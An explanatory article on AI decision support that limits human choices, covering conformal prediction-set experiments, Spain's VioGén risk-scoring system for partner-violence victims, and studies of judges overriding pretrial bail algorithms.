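If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.46 for coyote, 0.27 for dog, 0.22 for wolf and 0.05 for fox, the list is "coyote, dog". If it gives another photograph 0.93 for fox, the list is "fox". The list gets longer when the classifier is less confident.

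The 18th score is the right threshold because it gives the right label an 18 in 20 chance of being on the list, provided the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19. The right label's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and if it is among the lowest 18, it is no higher than the threshold. Statisticians call the share of lists that include the right label the coverage. A bad classifier gets the same coverage, but its lists are too long to help anyone.

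Very high coverage requires more data. With 19 calibration photographs, the highest available threshold gives 95% coverage. An agency that wanted 99% would have to list all four animals every time unless it had at least 99 calibration photographs.

### Why a shorter list can help

If the person has to choose from the list, two things must happen for the answer to be right. The list must contain the right label, and the person must pick it:

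accuracy = (chance that the right label is on the list) × (chance that the person picks it when it is there)

Shortening the list lowers the first number and usually raises the second. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for the camera photographs.

| Coverage | Average number of labels | Person right when the label is on the list | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 75% | 75% |
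| 98% | 2.5 | 85% | 83% |
| 95% | 1.9 | 92% | 87% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 95% | 86% |
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 80% |

In the top row the person works alone, and in the bottom row the classifier has effectively decided. The best result is in between, where the person chooses between two animals that the classifier cannot tell apart. For instance, a ranger may know that the camera is next to a farm with dogs. Coverage of 95% gives a better result than 98% here because the shorter list prevents more wrong answers than it causes. No formula gives the second column of percentages in advance, so finding the best coverage requires an experiment with people.

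### An experiment with noisy photographs

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran such an experiment with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed something from one of 16 categories, such as a bear, a boat or a clock, with visual noise that made it hard to recognise. People who chose from all 16 categories were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. Adding a person usually makes things worse when the AI is the more accurate of the two, as it was here.

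The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration, which allowed 120 different thresholds. They collected answers for every list those thresholds could produce, so they could calculate how accurate people were at each level of coverage. At the best levels, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than either the classifier or people working alone.

Testing every threshold this thoroughly would be impractical for an organisation, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also developed a faster search. It assumes that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. The search starts with a threshold in the middle of the range. If the person answers correctly, they would also have answered correctly with every shorter list that contains the right label, and wrongly with those that don't. If they answer wrongly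 although the list contains the right label, they would also have answered wrongly with every longer list. If the list lacks the right label, every shorter list lacks it too, so they would have answered wrongly with those as well. Each answer therefore gives the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, and the search repeats the process on the rest.

Nobody can verify the assumption for a single answer, because the same person can't judge a photograph for the first time with two different lists. It did hold on average, since people were more accurate with shorter lists unless the photographs were very easy. Even when the researchers scrambled the results for every photograph to violate the assumption, one version of the search still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

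### Why leaving the list made people less accurate

The experiment also compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient one, in which they could click "Other" and pick any of the remaining categories. People were more accurate in the strict version at every level of coverage worth using, even though the lenient version let them recover when the list left out the right label.

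With 95% coverage, the list contains the right answer for 950 of 1,000 photographs and omits it for 50. People who can choose outside the list may therefore lose more right answers than they gain, even if they rarely leave a list that contains the right one. Suppose they leave 4% of those 950 lists, or 38, and would have been right on 30 of them had they stayed. To break even, they would have to find the right answer for 30 of the 50 photographs where the list omits it, and those are likely to be the hardest.

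The data fit this account. In the lenient version, people gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list more often than they found a right answer outside it. This comparison is somewhat biased against the lenient version, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the strict version would not have prevented them. The difference in accuracy, however, was measured directly and does not depend on the explanation.

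The comparison of hard and soft limits for infusion pumps leads to the same conclusion. All wrong labels are equally bad here, so if people don't treat the list as a warning, the hard limit is better whenever more than half of the departures from the list that affect the outcome are mistakes. That share depends on what people know. In this experiment the participants saw the same noisy photograph as the classifier, so they had no extra information about any particular case. The ranger who knows about the farm dogs would presumably be right to leave the list more often, so the result might well be different.

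### A wildfire game

Many real decisions come in sequences, where each choice changes the options that follow. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with a computer game in which players try to contain a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 squares. At each step the player puts out the fire in one burning square, while the other fires may spread to neighbouring squares that still have trees. A fire burns for three steps unless the player puts it out. The score is the number of green squares left at the end.

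The system greys out some of the burning squares, and the player cannot select those. It builds the list of permitted squares at each step from the judgement of an AI that has learned to play the game:

1. The AI gives every burning square a value according to how useful it would be to put out that fire now.
2. The system rescales these values so that the best square has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount to every value except the best.
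4. The player may choose any square whose value is then within a distance ε of the best one.

Suppose the rescaled values are 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. If we ignore the random amounts, a distance of 0.1 lets the player choose from the first two squares, and 0.4 from the first three. At a distance of 1 the player can choose any fire, and near 0 the player has almost no option except the square the AI rates highest.

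The random amounts make the average result change gradually as ε changes, so the best value is easier to search for. The search splits the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and has people play games using the value at the middle of each. It drops any interval whose average result is too far below the best, splits the remaining ones in half, and repeats with more games each time. In a test on games the researchers had collected, this method found the best value and needed fewer games than an evenly spaced search to get equally close to it.

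The study had 1,600 participants, who played 10 games each. Straitouri and colleagues measured performance by the number of squares lost to fire, with slightly less weight on later losses. At the best value of ε, close to 0.1, players with the system did 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the AI alone. If a player working alone loses 40 squares, a player with the system loses about 28.1 and the AI alone about 28.8. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided players therefore comes from the AI, and the player's choice among the permitted squares saves less than one more square.

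That is a small gain, but advice usually produces a loss when the AI is the better of the two. Because ε can be set to give the player full freedom or almost none, the best value cannot do worse on average than the person alone, or noticeably worse than the AI alone. This guarantee depends on finding the best value, and choosing it from many after the games are over slightly overstates the combined system's performance. But several values beat the AI, and for those from 0.08 to 0.12 the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

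### People barred from the right answer

When people must choose from an algorithm's list, they sometimes get a question wrong that they would have answered correctly alone. For example, a ranger may recognise a wolf in a photograph but be unable to choose "wolf" because it is not on the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

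Let y be the right label for photograph x, let ŷ be the label that the person would choose alone, and let C(x) be the list. If a shorter list that contains the right label never makes a person miss it, the harm for one photograph is

h = 1 if ŷ = y and y ∉ C(x), and h = 0 otherwise.

The average of h is the share of cases in which the person would have chosen the correct label without the list, but the list leaves it out. Calculating this share requires only the correct labels and the answers people gave on their own, so an organisation can estimate the harm before imposing the list on anyone.

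In the row with 95% coverage in the table above, the person alone gets 750 of 1,000 photographs right, and 50 lists lack the right label. If the person alone would have been right about 20 of those 50, the system loses those 20 right answers, and the harm is 2%. On the other 950 photographs, the number of right answers rises from 730 to 874, a gain of 144.

The assumption behind the formula is the same one that nobody can verify for a single answer. A weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, is that people on average pick the right label at least as often from a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption the true harm lies between two bounds:

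P(ŷ = y and y ∉ C) ≤ average harm ≤ P(ŷ = y and y ∉ C) + P(ŷ ≠ y and y ∈ C)

The extra term on the right accounts for people who would have answered correctly alone but are confused by a list that contains the correct label. There can't be more of these people than wrong answers from such lists, and people give no more wrong answers from those lists than they would have given alone. In the example, the person alone gets 220 of the 950 photographs wrong, so the upper bound is 2% + 22% = 24%. A range from 2% to 24% is not much help to a manager, and according to the paper, the gap between the bounds is often large.

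To keep the harm below a chosen limit, they collect n calibration cases with the right label and the person's unaided answer. They then look for the shortest lists that satisfy

(n × observed harm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the lists may keep a person from the right answer in at most nine cases. With fewer than 99 cases, no list can meet a 1% limit, even if none of the cases shows harm. If the formula's assumption holds, the expected harm in new cases stays within the limit.

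When the method was applied to the noisy photographs, every list shorter than the full set of categories caused some harm. With a limit of 1%, the method ruled out the lists that gave the highest accuracy. An organisation that uses strict lists therefore has to decide how many right answers it will block in exchange for higher average accuracy. The worked example with a ceiling on a person's choice had the same trade-off, but a wrong diagnosis that the list stopped a doctor from correcting is harder to defend than an action that is slightly too low.

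The person could also help build the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a system that revises its list over several rounds using the person's feedback. The system is meant to recover options the person missed without losing the ones they already had right. This design seems more natural where people have private information, because that information can then affect the list as well as the final choice.

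### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Coverage of 95% means that, over many cases, 95% of lists contain the right label. It doesn't measure uncertainty about a particular case, although Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied papers describe it as a personalised measure of uncertainty. Suppose 40 of 1,000 photographs show wolves, and the lists for 20 of them omit "wolf". If the lists for only 30 of the other 960 photographs omit the right label, overall coverage is 95%, but a ranger who has to choose from the lists can identify at most half of the wolves.

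The agency could calibrate separately for each animal, which would give wolves their own guarantee. If wolves appeared at the same frequency, it would need about 2,500 photographs to get 100 of wolves. There would still be no guarantee for each individual photograph. Hullman and colleagues explain that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. The guarantee for wolves also fails if the agency moves its cameras to a valley with different animals, because the new photographs no longer resemble the calibration data.

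Small calibration sets also make coverage less predictable. In the example with 19 photographs, 90% is the average coverage over all the sets of 19 that the agency might have drawn. For about one set in twenty, the true coverage would be below 78%. The typical deviation from the average falls from nearly 7 percentage points with 19 photographs to less than 3 with 120. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) concludes that the method remains valuable in medicine when there are enough calibration data, and recommends guarantees that apply to the set actually drawn.

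Coverage also counts all omissions equally, but leaving a deadly skin cancer off a list is worse than leaving off a harmless rash. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds lists that aim to reduce severe errors and then tests whether the data support a claimed limit on the rate of those errors. It could certify an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but no limit of 1% in any of its three medical settings. There were too few severe cases to certify a 1% limit even with no errors. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 severe cases in a row without an error, compared with 59 for a limit of 5%. Testing several claims at once raises both numbers.

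People use lists in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe some people who form their own view and then check whether it is on the list, and others who read the list before looking carefully at the picture. Clinicians in one study used lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. The same list can therefore help one person and mislead another. Lists also leave out the classifier's scores, so a ranger who sees "coyote, dog" doesn't learn that the classifier gave coyote 0.46 and dog 0.27. Adding the scores would give people more information, but they would again have to decide how far to trust them.

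### Whether people would accept a strict list

The participants in both experiments worked for pay under rules they could not change. Professionals often have more say over which tools they use, and a shortlist cannot improve their accuracy if they refuse to use it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. They were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and being allowed larger adjustments made little difference. Using the model more often also improved their forecasts, because it was more accurate than they were.

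A forecast that people can move only a few points up or down is an option set, like one with a floor and ceiling in delegation theory, with the model's number in the middle. The experiments suggest that a narrow range of choice may be enough to make a hard limit acceptable, and that widening the range might reduce accuracy without increasing acceptance much. They do not show that people need the freedom to ignore an algorithm. However, the participants were making forecasts for a small reward, and someone who believes that a patient has a disease missing from the list may not be satisfied with a choice between two others.

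### Experts and stronger AI

In the photograph and wildfire game experiments, members of the public did simple tasks. Both papers acknowledge this and mention the cost of larger studies, though their own studies cost only £7,150 and £5,280. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have required doctors or other practising experts to choose from a list shortened by AI.

The nearest evidence comes from studies with other designs. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study in which doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases when they used a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. That supports showing professionals a list, but isn't evidence for or against requiring them to choose from it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists with the sets of labels that experts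 had given to images of cervical cells. The two matched exactly only about a third of the time. Where experts consider more than one label correct, a guarantee about "the right label" is less meaningful, and a strict list could rule out answers that a competent colleague would accept.

Human and AI judgements can also be pooled without restricting anyone's options, though no single person then makes the final choice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic patient descriptions. Pooled diagnoses from medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than those from either group alone, because the two made different mistakes. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, combine pooling with a shortened list by having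 several people choose from the same list. They found that selecting the right people for each image improved accuracy, though only in a simulation based on answers people had already given.

Better AI could make these shortlists less useful. The classifier in the photograph experiment and the AI in the wildfire game both use designs published by 2015, and they already beat the participants. If a current system is right 98% of the time, a person choosing from its list can add at most two percentage points, which may not justify paying that person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a general version of this objection. A person working with AI does better than either alone only while the AI is strong enough to help the person but too weak to replace them. That range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, and once the AI is too strong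 for that range, the best policy is to leave the person out.

Once the AI is better at everything else, the main reason to keep the person is therefore that they know things the AI doesn't. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge. A strict list is also most likely to do damage when the person has such knowledge, because the classifier could exclude an option that the person has good reason to choose. A useful next experiment would give some participants a relevant fact that the AI lacks and compare strict and lenient lists again. If strict lists still did better, the case for hard limits would extend to workplaces where people know things that are missing from the data. If they did worse, the results so far would apply mainly to tasks that AI may soon do well enough alone.

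## Spain's police risk score for victims of partner violence

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, an algorithm called VioGén rates her risk of another attack. The rating sets the minimum protection the police must give her, which the officer on the case can increase but not reduce. The Interior Ministry introduced the system in 2007, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The police had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current official protocol. Unlike the volunteers who labelled noisy photographs, these officers often know facts about a case that are not among the algorithm's inputs.

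### From the complaint to a risk level

An officer interviews the woman, tries to check her account against witnesses and records, then fills in a form. The version in use from 2019 has 35 indicators, and the officer marks each as present, absent or unknown. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020) groups them under five headings: the history of violence, the aggressor, the woman's vulnerabilities, any children, and aggravating circumstances. The indicators include whether the man has threatened or attempted suicide and whether the woman thinks he could kill her.

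The software adds the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, which had a maximum total of 77.019.

| Total | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Negligible |
| Up to 21.886 | Low |
| Up to 34.715 | Medium |
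| Up to 45.284 | High |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The developers built and tested that version on 3,907 cases from late 2015, which they followed until April 2016. They chose the cut-offs to miss few dangerous cases, accepting more false alarms, and to put most of the worst cases high on the scale. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources the police had for protecting them.

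Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk that the man will kill the woman. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) explains that if this risk is high, the software raises the level by one step before the officer sees it and adds a warning for the judge and prosecutor. In the developers' tests, the calculation flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and 40% of those that did not. About 0.03% of the women in the system have later been killed by a partner. At those rates, among 100,000 women, the calculation would flag 25 of the 30 who would be killed and about 40,000 who would not. A flag may justify a step up in protection, but it is weak evidence that a particular woman will be killed.

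### What each level triggers

Officers must carry out specific measures for each risk level. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation that The Star republished. At higher levels, the police patrol near the woman's home and monitor the man's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her around the clock. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at negligible or low risk, 12% were at medium risk, and fewer than 1% were at higher levels.

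Officers then reassess the risk with a second form, which also covers changes such as whether the man has kept his distance. Under the 2019 rules they had to do this within 72 hours at the extreme level, 7 days at high, 30 at medium, 60 at low and 90 at negligible. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) describes a woman rated at medium risk who went to the police in January 2025 and died in a fire at her home about three weeks later. The police arrested her former partner. Her rating allowed 30 days before the next check, while a high rating would have required one within 7 days.

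Judges also receive the score when they consider a restraining order, but it does not bind them. If a judge refuses the order, the police must still provide the protection that goes with the victim's risk level.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Officers may raise the risk score but never lower it. The ministry's 2020 guide lets them correct the result "al alza" (upwards), and San Martín Segura (2023), in *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género*, confirms that they may not reduce it. The 2025 protocol keeps this rule for both first assessments and reassessments. Its list of definitions says only that officers can "modify" the result, which may be one reason some press accounts say officers can overrule the score without mentioning the limit.

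The rule makes the score a floor, so officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose that leaving an endangered woman without protection does 50 times as much harm as protecting a woman who would have been safe. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. To justify withdrawing it, an officer would have to be about 98% sure that no attack was coming, even though the woman may have been too frightened or ashamed to tell everything in her interview. Adding protection requires much less evidence. A floor is also useful when officers have too many cases, because they then have a reason to prefer lower risk levels, which mean less work.

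The ministry designed the first form on the same principle. San Martín Segura explains that this form can overstate risk so that it misses few dangers, while the reassessment form puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. A risk level that starts too high can therefore come down when an officer later fills in the reassessment form.

The argument is weaker when police time is fixed. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day and that his staff could not protect every victim. Needless patrols for one woman may take hours from another who needs them, so the harm of a false alarm may be far more than a fiftieth of the harm of a missed danger. Officers cannot correct this by moving protection from one woman to the other if they can only raise risk levels.

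The rule also restricts only the result, not the answers that produce it. Officers decide whether to mark indicators such as jealousy or harassment as present, so an officer who thought a case was exaggerated could mark fewer of them. This would be similar to how nurses bypassed the dose limits on infusion pumps by skipping the drug library, but harder to detect.

The floor protects women when an officer underestimates the danger, but if the algorithm sets the risk level too low, they depend on an officer to notice and raise it.

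### Where the 95% figure comes from

According to nearly every account of VioGén, officers keep the automatic score about 95% of the time. Eticas and the BBC trace the figure to 2014, and Eticas attributes it to a doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. San Martín Segura notes that the thesis covers the use of the forms up to December 2013. The ministry has since rewritten the form more than once and added the calculation for lethal risk. Officials also gave the Times a figure of about 95%, but they may have been repeating the old number, or little may have changed.

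The acceptance rate probably overstates how often officers agree with the score. Officers cannot lower the score, so a case counts as an acceptance even when the officer thinks the score is too high. A high rate also doesn't show whether officers check the score carefully. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. If so, officers accept some scores because they lack time.

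### Repeat attacks and killings

About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk, according to ministry figures in The Star. Combined with the 95% figure, these rates limit how much officers' corrections could achieve. If officers raised 5% of low ratings, they would raise 50 out of every 1,000, while 140 of those 1,000 women would report another attack. Even if all 50 were among the 140, officers would have raised the ratings of only about a third of the women who reported another attack.

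Since 2007, current or former partners had killed 990 women in Spain, 247 of whom had a VioGén score. The ministry would not disclose those scores, so the Times reporters used reports by a judicial agency from 2010 to 2022, which gave the risk levels of 98 of the women killed. Of these 98, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner.

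Lobna Hemid received a low risk score after she went to the police near Madrid in January 2022. Her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and he killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that the police never interviewed them. Officers can raise the risk level, but that is of little use if nobody collects the information that would justify raising it.

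The score can still be informative even though 55 of the 98 women killed were at the two lowest risk levels, because most women in the system were at those levels. Roughly 85% of active cases are there, so a score with no predictive value would have put about 83 of the 98 women there. The actual numbers imply that killings were more than four times as common, per case, at medium risk and above. This estimate is rough because the share of cases at each level has changed over the years.

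Police protection makes the figures harder to interpret. If the police guarded women at medium risk so well that only 10% suffered another attack, compared with 14% of women at low risk, the score would seem to rank the two groups the wrong way round even though the system was working. The ministry points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped. But Spain also created specialised courts and police units under a 2004 law and introduced electronic bracelets to track aggressors, so the overall fall does not show how much VioGén contributed.

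### A comparison that would tell more

Testing the protection by withholding it from a random group of women would be unethical. Analysts could instead compare women just below and just above a cut-off. A woman with a total of 21.8 and one with 22.0 face nearly the same danger, but the first is classified as low risk and the second as medium, so the second gets more protection. If 14% of women just below the cut-off suffered another attack and 10% of those just above it did, the extra protection would probably be preventing another attack on about four in every 100 women. The analysts would have to group women by their original totals, even when an officer had raised their risk level. The ministry should already have the data for this.

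That comparison would measure the value of protection near a cut-off, but not whether the score improves on an officer's own judgement. To test that, officers could record their own rating before seeing the algorithm's, as the researcher Ujué Agudo has proposed. The ministry could then check whose ratings better predicted further attacks among women who received the same protection. It would also learn how often officers would have rated the risk lower than the algorithm did, which existing records do not show.

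### The Eticas audit and the replies

Eticas first offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside in 2018, but it never took place. Eticas then examined the system from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock soon after an attack, and 35% never learned their risk level. Eticas acknowledges that the sample is not representative, but the complaints are plausible and concern the answers used to calculate the score.

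The statistical part of the audit is weaker. Eticas had no access to VioGén scores, so it used court records of 126 women who had reported violence before their partners killed them. It counted the 71 who had received no protection order as cases VioGén had missed, although a judge decides on those orders. It also concluded that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children, because 6 of 21 had received protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. Those figures describe protection orders rather than VioGén scores, and with only 21 women in the smaller group, the gap could be due to chance.

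Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit, asking the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" He is right about the homicide analysis, but Eticas had no data because the ministry withheld it. He also fears that an outside audit could endanger women whose cases are on file. That is a good reason to keep individual records confidential, but a poor one for withholding the number of women killed at each risk level.

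Eticas also objected that the cut-offs depend on police resources, and claimed that the system "only gives the number of 'extreme' risk scores it can afford". That claim seems too strong, since the number of women at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But if staffing influenced the cut-offs at all, a judge may not realise that "low risk" partly means "low priority for the police". In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing a negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a case against the state in 2020.

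Eticas considers VioGén an automated system in practice because officers so rarely change the score. Morondo Taramundi adds that officers without enough training in gender violence may use the score to avoid responsibility for the decision. The ministry says the officer makes the decision. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, argues that it helps most when a young, inexperienced officer sees a woman late at night. Pueyo and the critics could both be right, because an inexperienced officer has the most to gain from the score but is also less likely to notice when it is too low.

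### What VioGén 2 changed

VioGén 2 replaced the old system on June 30, 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials described it as a long-planned update and said that requiring more information about each woman would make the ratings more accurate. The new system drops the negligible risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the old label (literally "not appreciated") clashed with the serious attacks that sometimes followed it. The software still doesn't learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed during use.

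The new label does not always mean that a woman is reassessed sooner. Officers must reassess a low-risk woman within 60 days if a court order or sentence is in force against the man, and within 90 days if not. A woman who would have been at negligible risk under the old rules is now reassessed a month sooner if there is such an order or sentence, and otherwise waits as long as before. A woman who would have been at low risk, but has no such order or sentence in force, may now wait 90 days instead of 60, unless the new form puts her at a higher level.

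Officers still cannot lower a risk level, but they can end active monitoring of a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. The police must also have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the first court hearing. Ending monitoring reduces her protection, so a study of officers' discretion should count these closures as well as the levels they raise.

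The system is still expanding. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026) is an agreement to add the Extremadura region's services. VioGén 2's new protocol took effect everywhere on the same day, which missed a good opportunity to test the new form against the old one. The form could have been introduced first at randomly chosen police stations, while every woman kept some protection. A simple before-and-after comparison will also be difficult, because the new low level includes women from both groups behind the 8% and 14% figures.

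## Judges and officials who may depart from a score

Spanish police officers can only raise VioGén's risk level, but American bail judges can usually depart from an algorithm's recommendation in either direction. This freedom lets judges correct the algorithm's mistakes, but also make new ones. Researchers have tried to measure whether such departures do more good than harm in courts, hiring and child protection, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

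### How a pretrial score becomes a recommendation

Shortly after an arrest, a US judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant without payment, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand cash bail (a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail) or order detention. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help with this decision. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime.

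Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation. The formula reflects local law, resources and tolerance for risk, so two counties can give the same defendant identical scores but opposite recommendations. The judge may reject the recommendation, but it becomes a soft limit if the law presumes that the judge will follow it and requires a reason for departing from it.

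*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations to an algorithm's predictions changed judges' bail decisions in Kentucky, even though the predictions stayed the same.

### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's own algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

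On average, these overrides made decisions less accurate. The rate of misconduct, defined in this study as missing a court date or getting arrested again, was 2.4 percentage points higher among released defendants than it would have been if the algorithm had picked the same number of people to release. Of the 62 judges, 10% did better than the algorithm, 90% did worse, and 69% did worse than a random draw would have done.

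A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because he or she prefers to release more people, so the comparison keeps the number of releases the same. Suppose a judge releases 85 of 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues compare those 85 with the 85 who had the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's 85 commit misconduct, leniency cannot be the reason, because both groups are the same size.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

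Judges jailed some of the 85 lowest-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers worked around this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others.

The method considers only defendants whose scores are at or below a cut-off. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of them, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90%, and the rate is 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. This is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm decided alone and released everyone up to the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to the results of all 62 judges at a range of cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release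 rate.

Without the near-random assignment, the records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Using that assignment, even a cautious version of the method, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, puts the share at 87% or more.

The comparison with a random draw is less secure. The lines imply that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if they went free, while the actual rate among the 83% whom judges released was 15.9%. Both figures can be right only if the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, which would make them safer than those released. That may be true, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and an error of that size would move the 9% by about six points.

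The evidence that some judges beat the algorithm is also weak, since 10% of 62 judges is about six people, with a standard error of about four. But the differences between judges are probably not all luck, because judges who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

The more skilled judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the more skilled judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or charges of violence against an adult. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight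 to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the skilled ones and let only them overrule the algorithm. A court could more easily add the useful facts to the algorithm, or train every judge to look for them.

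### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the court the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Counts in a longer version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. The judge required cash bail from about 25% of defendants either way, so the PSA affected which defendants had to pay bail more than it affected how many did.

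Randomisation makes it possible to work around the missing outcomes. Suppose each half contains 1,000 cases, and the judge demands cash bail in 250 cases in each half. Police rearrest 160 of the 750 people released without bail in the half without the PSA, and 150 of the 750 in the half with it. Let T be the number of people in each half who would be rearrested if everyone were released without bail. T is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves.

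Without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail from 250 defendants. T − 160 of them were risky, so the other 250 − (T − 160) = 410 − T demands were needless. With the PSA, 400 − T demands were needless. The PSA therefore prevented 10 wrong releases and 10 needless demands for bail, whatever T is. In the real trial, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

The PSA alone would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, and would have done so needlessly more often than the judge. The missing outcomes do not cancel out in this comparison, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the result. They conclude that the judge is preferable to the PSA if needlessly requiring bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judge,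 but much stronger models now exist.

The judge in Wisconsin did better than the algorithm, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured performance. The PSA's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions, and the trial counted the extra needless bail against it. Angelova and colleagues would have adjusted the PSA's cut-off until it recommended bail as often as the judge required it, then compared how risky the people selected by each were.

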